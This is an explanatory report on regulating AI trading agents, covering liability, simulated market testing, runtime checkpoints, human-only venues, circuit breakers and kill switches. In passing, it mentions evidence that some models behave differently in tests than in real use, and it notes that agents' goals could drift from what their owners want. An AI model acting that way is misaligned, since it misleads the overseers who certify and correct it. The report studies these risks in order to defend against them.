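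A stockbroker who disobeys a client can lose a bonus, a job or a license, but a program has no license to revoke. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways of controlling agents, may work poorly for AI systems that people cannot interpret and that act too quickly for anyone to watch. Kolt therefore calls for technical and legal systems that make AI agents more visible and assign liability for the harm they cause.

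The comparison is useful, but it does not mean that agency law already applies. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. On that view, a customer is responsible for an agent much as they would be for a spreadsheet with a mistake in it. This supports Robinhood's position, but the reasoning fits less well when the tool chooses what to buy, and even less well if it delegates part of the job to a second agent unknown to the customer. Human agents generally need permission to delegate like this.

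Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy $200 of a company's shares, but it buys 200 shares at $50 each, spending $10,000. If the price falls by 5% before the customer notices, they lose $500 instead of $10. If this happens to one in 1,000 of Robinhood's 200,000 agent customers, those 200 customers lose an extra $98,000 in total. A developer that could fix the fault for $50,000 should do so, but it has little reason to if the customers bear the losses, and no single customer would pay for the fix.

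The broker could also have prevented the mistake. Robinhood lets customers limit how much an agent can trade at a time, and a default limit of $1,000 would have blocked the order. This suggests dividing responsibility by who could most easily have prevented the loss. The customer would be responsible for the goal and for ordinary investment risk, the broker for missing or faulty limits, and the developer for defects it knew about or should have found.

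Dividing liability in this way would make lawsuits more complicated. It is often hard to tell whether a model misunderstood a clear instruction or the customer gave an unclear one, and legal fees could easily exceed a $490 loss. Developers might also respond by forbidding customers to use their models for trading. Customers who then switched to a freely downloadable model might have nobody to sue, and a company set up abroad with few assets could offer them an agent with little risk of having to pay damages.

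Brokers are easier to hold responsible, because customers need a broker to trade on an American stock exchange and regulators can fine brokers or shut them down. If brokers were liable for every loss, many would refuse outside agents or charge everyone more. A narrower rule could make brokers repay losses only on orders that broke the customer's recorded limits. This would cover an agent that spent $10,000 when its limit was $1,000, but not one that stayed within its limit and bought shares in the wrong company.

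## Should agents be tested, separated from people or halted?

Liability rules deal with one agent's mistake at a time, so they are little help if thousands of agents stay within their owners' limits but together cause a crash. Regulators could instead test agents together before giving them access, keep them out of markets meant for people, or halt trading when something goes wrong. Only trading halts have a long record in financial markets, and economists still disagree about how well they work. Testing could reveal dangers that firms' own checks miss, but nobody knows how well a simulated market predicts a real one. Separation will be hard to enforce once ordinary people trade through agents.

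### Testing agents together

Developers often test a trading program on past prices. Suppose an agent sells its owner's $10,000 holding in a small company whenever the shares fall 3% in a day. This rule looks prudent in the test, because the agent avoids the worst falls. But if 1,000 customers with the same holding use the agent, a 3% fall sets off $10 million of sales. That might push the price down another 4%, which would trigger other agents that sell after a 5% fall. The test can't show this, because past prices don't change when the agent sells.

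A tester can study agents in a simulated market, where the agents' own orders set the price. The tester gives many agents cash and shares, releases bad news and watches what they do. Repeating the scenario with one change at a time shows what makes a fall in prices worse. If prices drop much further with 1,000 copies of one model than with a mixture of models, the agents' similarity is a likely cause.

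Central banks have started to build such a market. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of fixed-rule programs. BIS also wants to find out what makes the models act alike, whether they amplify market stress, and how to change their behavior. It plans to produce a prototype and a report rather than a test that agents must pass. The project studies how funds divide their money among investments, so it may reveal little about retail agents that place individual orders or bets.

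The nearest precedent is a kind of stress test that the Bank of England already runs with financial firms over several rounds, in which the firms respond as they learn what the others have done. A fund might plan to raise cash by selling bonds, then learn that the banks it was counting on would refuse to buy them. Breeden said that AI makes this work more important.

Tests outside trading also suggest that checking agents one at a time is not enough. *From Tasks to Teams* examined six models on financial and shopping tasks and found hazards that ordinary leaderboard scores don't show. One was the race condition, in which the result depends on which agent acts first. If two agents see $1,000 in an account and each spends $800, the account is overdrawn even though neither agent made an obvious mistake.

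The main objection to testing is that a simulation is only as realistic as the other traders in it. In IBM's early experiment, prices settled reliably when people traded only with people or programs only with programs, but not when the two groups traded together. Customers give their agents different instructions, so a model that passes with neutral instructions may still cause trouble when told to chase trends. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Simulations therefore look more useful for finding dangerous conditions than for certifying that an agent is safe.

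### What volatility figures can miss

A tester also has to account for the order of gains and losses, which volatility and the number of losing days don't capture. Suppose one market falls 1% a day for three days and then rises 1% a day for three, while another falls 1% and rises 1% on alternate days. Both have three losing days in six and the same volatility, but someone who has to sell after the third day has lost about 3% in the first market and about 1% in the second.

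Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proved that the figures regulators usually monitor can miss this difference completely. In the simplest version of the model,

return = β × direction of the last move + news

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. β is positive if most traders trade in the direction of the last move, which tends to make price moves continue, and negative if most trade against it, which tends to make them reverse. Changing the sign of β changes neither trading volume nor how often returns of a given size occur. The two markets therefore have the same volatility, the same frequency of large losses and the same value-at-risk, a common estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day.

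However, falls last much longer in the herding market. If β is as large as one standard deviation of the news, each move in that market has an 84% chance of continuing in the same direction, and falls last 6.3 periods on average. In the other market, the chance is 16% and falls last 1.2 periods on average.

A regulator could tell the markets apart by counting how often two moves in a row go the same way. By Aldridge's formula, 108 observations are enough to be right at least 95% of the time if β is half as large as the typical news. About 2,700 are enough if β is a tenth as large as the typical news.

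The proof is sound for the market it describes, but its model leaves out volatile periods. In hourly cryptocurrency data from 2024 to 2026, the same kind of test found no clear sign of herding, yet bad hours still came in clusters, which Aldridge attributes to such periods. Regulators would have to allow for them before blaming agents for a long fall.

The model also shows how an agent can look safe when tested alone. A herd-follower in the model sells half of a full holding after each fall, so it never has more than two bad periods in a row. But the market's falls last longer when there are more herd-followers.

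The number of agents can matter as much as their design. Aldridge simulated profit-seeking traders who could follow the herd, trade against it or stay out. When 15% of them started out following the herd, nearly all ended up staying out, but when 40% did, 98% ended up following it. Price falls lasted 3.6 periods on average when all of them followed the herd, compared with 2.6 when only the original herd traded. Agents could therefore pass a test while few customers use them, then destabilize the market after they become popular.

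### Singapore's checkpoint

Testing an agent before giving it market access cannot catch everything it does later. On 3 July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a framework for checking each action as it happens. MAS developed the framework, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with banks and technology firms. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

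*Taming the Agent* (Majewski, 2026) lists four ways the checkpoint can respond to a proposed action: approve it, reject it, send it to a person for review, or let it go ahead but flag it for closer monitoring. Suppose a customer allows an agent to buy up to $500 a day of shares in large companies. The checkpoint would approve a $300 order for Apple and reject one for $3,000. If the agent proposed a $300 order for a company it had never traded, the checkpoint might send the order to a person. It would also record each proposal and decision so that an investigator could later reconstruct what happened.

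This resembles the pre-trade controls that trading firms already use, but it checks whether the agent has permission to act as well as whether the order looks like a mistake. If the extra step took even a few milliseconds, it would ruin a high-frequency strategy, but it would hardly affect a language model that needs several seconds to decide. Human review is a bigger problem, because the price may have moved by the time somebody looks at the order.

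Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is aimed at agents that can act on their own, including by submitting trading orders. The trials so far have instead covered routine payments, document reviews in wealth management, and drafting material for clients, according to A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*. Nobody has shown how well the checkpoint works in a fast-moving market.

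Such a checkpoint also can't detect herding on its own. If 1,000 agents spread across ten brokers each submit an order to sell $5,000 of the same shares, every order may be within its owner's limits. Someone would have to add up the orders across brokers to see that $5 million of shares was about to be sold.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie notes that it isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't signal what future guidance will require. However, Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a law firm's commentary, points out that earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary projects with industry and came to shape what supervisors asked about. It advises firms to expect the same of SAFR.

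### Could people have a market to themselves?

Some venues already reserve part of their business for ordinary customers. NYRA keeps two betting pools for retail bettors, and the New York Stock Exchange has had a program since 2012 that offers individuals' orders slightly better prices. The exchange's rules exclude orders that originate from a trading algorithm. This would seem to exclude an order generated by a customer's AI agent, even if the customer is a small investor. The exchange relies on brokers to certify which orders qualify.

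A human-only venue would protect people from agents that trade better than they do, but it would also lose the automated market makers that keep spreads narrow. Suppose a contract is worth 60 cents, and a person can buy it for 61 cents in a market with automated makers. If the best offer in a human-only market is 65 cents, the person is better off there only if avoiding skilled traders saves them more than four cents per contract. It probably wouldn't save them that much in many small markets. A human-only pari-mutuel pool might still leave people better off, because it needs no market makers.

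Skilled traders profit from less skilled ones, so few would want to use an agent-only venue where they could trade only with each other. Prices there would also drift apart from those on the human-only venue. If a contract cost 55 cents on the human-only venue and 60 on the agent-only one, anybody with access to both could buy at 55 and sell at 60. That profit would give agents' owners a strong reason to get into the human-only venue.

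It would be difficult to keep agents out of a market reserved for people. A venue can verify that an account belongs to a real person, but not who made the trading decisions. If someone asks an agent what to buy and then types in the order by hand, the order looks human to the venue. Online poker sites face the same problem. They ban fully automated play and software advice during a hand, and they look for players whose decisions are too consistent or too close to the mathematical ideal. A market could do the same, but it would have very little data on a person who places three bets a week.

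The US Congress tried to protect people from automated buyers in 2016, when it passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. Brokers had been using software to buy concert tickets in bulk before fans could. The law bans getting around the controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or keep its online queue fair, but it doesn't ban the software itself. It also bans reselling tickets that the reseller knew, or should have known, were obtained by getting around those controls.

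The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law alongside the states, did not bring its first cases until January 2021. Three New York brokers agreed to penalties of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In its next case, in August 2025, the FTC alleged that Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy more than 379,000 tickets in 14 months. The company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per customer, an average of fewer than six per account. The company denied using bots.

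In September 2025, the FTC also sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. It alleged that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits, because Ticketmaster collects another fee when a broker resells a ticket. A racetrack or prediction market that earns fees from automated traders would have a similar reason to overlook their violations.

The BOTS Act is a discouraging precedent because it has produced only a few cases in nine years, though that count doesn't show how many ticket brokers the law deterred. Financial regulators have one advantage over ticket sellers: financial brokers must verify their customers' identities, which makes it harder to open 49 false accounts. But identity checks only help against people who pose as many customers, not against one real customer who uses an agent without disclosing it.

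A ban could also hurt the people it aims to protect. Someone who relies on an agent to avoid paying too much would have to give it up or trade among professionals. Limits on speed or the number of accounts are easier to enforce than a ban on agents, because a venue can observe both without knowing whether a person or an agent made the decision.

### The 2010 flash crash

The third kind of rule stops trading when prices move too far. America's current limits are largely a response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines what happened using records of every account that traded these futures.

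The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If worried traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though there were no more real buyers than before. It sold 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes.

High-frequency traders bought some of them at first, but these firms hold few contracts at a time. The 16 fastest-trading accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts that day. Shortly before the low point, they sold roughly 2,000 and prices fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these accounts had reacted to price changes in the same way on the three previous days. Their normal way of trading couldn't absorb an order that large.

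By the low point, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and prices began to recover when it ended.

The pause covered only the futures. Prices of some individual shares kept falling, partly because of stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls to a set price. A retail investor with a $40 share might have set such an order at $36 to limit the loss. With hardly any buyers left, the share could have sold for $10. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, took place at prices at least 60% away from those just before. Exchanges later canceled these trades, but they did not cancel sales at 40% below the earlier price.

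### Price bands and halts

The fall was too brief and uneven to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers of the time. The SEC first introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares, but a single mistaken trade could set them off. In 2013, exchanges replaced these pauses with the price bands described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. Each share can now trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $50 can't trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. A stop-loss order can therefore no longer sell a share for $10 a few seconds after it traded at $40. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

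The SEC also tightened the market-wide rules. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. On 16 March, the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had begun trading. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. The group consisted of exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging a system that its own members ran. The halts gave investors time to think, but they did not stop prices from falling on bad news. On three of the four days,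 the index closed below the level at which trading had halted, and on the worst day it closed 12% down.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

The prospect of a halt may cause some of the selling that halts are meant to prevent. Suppose a 7% fall in the index triggers a halt, the index is down 6.5%, and a fund needs to raise cash today. If the fund waits, a halt may lock it in while the news gets worse, so it sells now. If other funds do the same, the index reaches the 7% trigger sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

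Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which this happens and looked for it in S&P 500 futures. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that between 2013 and 2020, volatility and trading rose as the market approached a halt, and that volatility rose faster near the threshold. This fits the model but does not prove it, since a market that has just fallen 6% would probably be volatile even without a circuit breaker.

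Other evidence is more favorable to halts. The World Federation of Exchanges (2022), in *Circuit breakers and market quality*, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, but the federation represents exchanges, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that when trading reopened, volatility and spreads rose at first, but the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen hardest. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, used a model to show that a well-calibrated halt can stop a run in which traders sell only because they fear that buyers will soon disappear.

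The clearest failure is the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016, with a threshold of only 5%. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China then abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts had delayed price discovery without stabilizing the market. Chen told Vereckey that volatile markets need wider thresholds, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone.

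AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a circuit breaker halts the market and so push prices closer to the halt. An agent can calculate the distance to the threshold every second, and if the threshold is a 7% fall, agents built on the same model might all decide to sell at 6%. Agents could also weaken the effect by buying if they see the fall as a bargain. Nobody has tested which is more likely. Simulating a market with and without a circuit breaker would be a good place to start.

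### Breeden's case for new guardrails

In a speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden argued that AI's abilities were growing faster and that finance would probably become more autonomous as a result. Her most immediate worry was cyberattacks. She also warned that trading agents might respond the same way to the same trigger and make a crisis worse, especially if their goals drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. Regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain agents' combined behavior, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

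She suggested that the Bank's simulations explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested that central banks could use AI to build a "digital twin" of the financial system and watch how its participants interact.

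Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She concluded that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that its existing frameworks were sufficient. In January, a committee of MPs had accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected that description in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

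A kill switch could stop all trading, as a circuit breaker does, or only the agents' trading. Stopping only the agents would let people keep trading, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. It could also remove the buyers a falling market needs. Suppose agents are trying to sell 10,000 shares, and other agents are offering to buy 8,000 of them. Switching off all the agents stops their selling, but a person who wants to sell 1,000 shares may then find no buyer. In Aldridge's model, market makers who leave come back only after trend-following has fallen well below the level that drove them out, so the damage could continue after the agents are switched back on. In most cases, a short pause for everyone would be safer.

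Building public aims into agents' objectives might prevent some crises from starting. A developer could reduce an agent's reward whenever its orders made a fall worse, much as Byrd's program penalized spoofing. Instructions can also have some effect, since telling agents to rely on a share's underlying value produced a smaller bubble in Ouyang and Sui's simulations. But someone has to pay for this restraint. In Aldridge's model, traders who bet against the herd lose money unless they are paid to do it, as market makers are through the spread. A customer whose agent held on to falling shares for the sake of financial stability might reasonably object, and could switch to an agent without that aim.

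These ideas were at a much earlier stage than the other market-wide measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| American price bands and market-wide halts | In force since 2013 |
| NYRA's pools for retail bettors | In force |
| SAFR checkpoints | Voluntary framework, with pilots planned |
| International guidance on adopting AI responsibly, from the Financial Stability Board | Draft published for consultation in June 2026 |
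| BIS simulation of language-model fund managers | Research project |
| Market-wide kill switch for faulty AI | Only floated |
| Public policy aims in agents' objectives | Only floated |

The opposing view is that regulators don't need special rules for AI. FINRA already applies its rules to brokerage firms whatever technology they use, and the Bank of England took a similar position for years. A price band protects an investor equally from a panicking fund manager, a typing error or a faulty agent. Regulators also don't have to define "AI agent" to enforce the band, so firms can't escape it by calling their software something else. The Nordic crash of 2022 began with a person's mistake, so a rule aimed only at AI would not have applied.

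This argument is convincing for trading halts, since the harm from a crash doesn't depend on who caused it. It is weaker for rules that assume a trained professional is watching. A European trading firm has to test its algorithm and be able to cancel all its orders at once, but a customer with a similar agent does not. Regulators could close that gap with a technology-neutral rule that requires brokers to provide the same safeguards for any program that trades through a customer's account.
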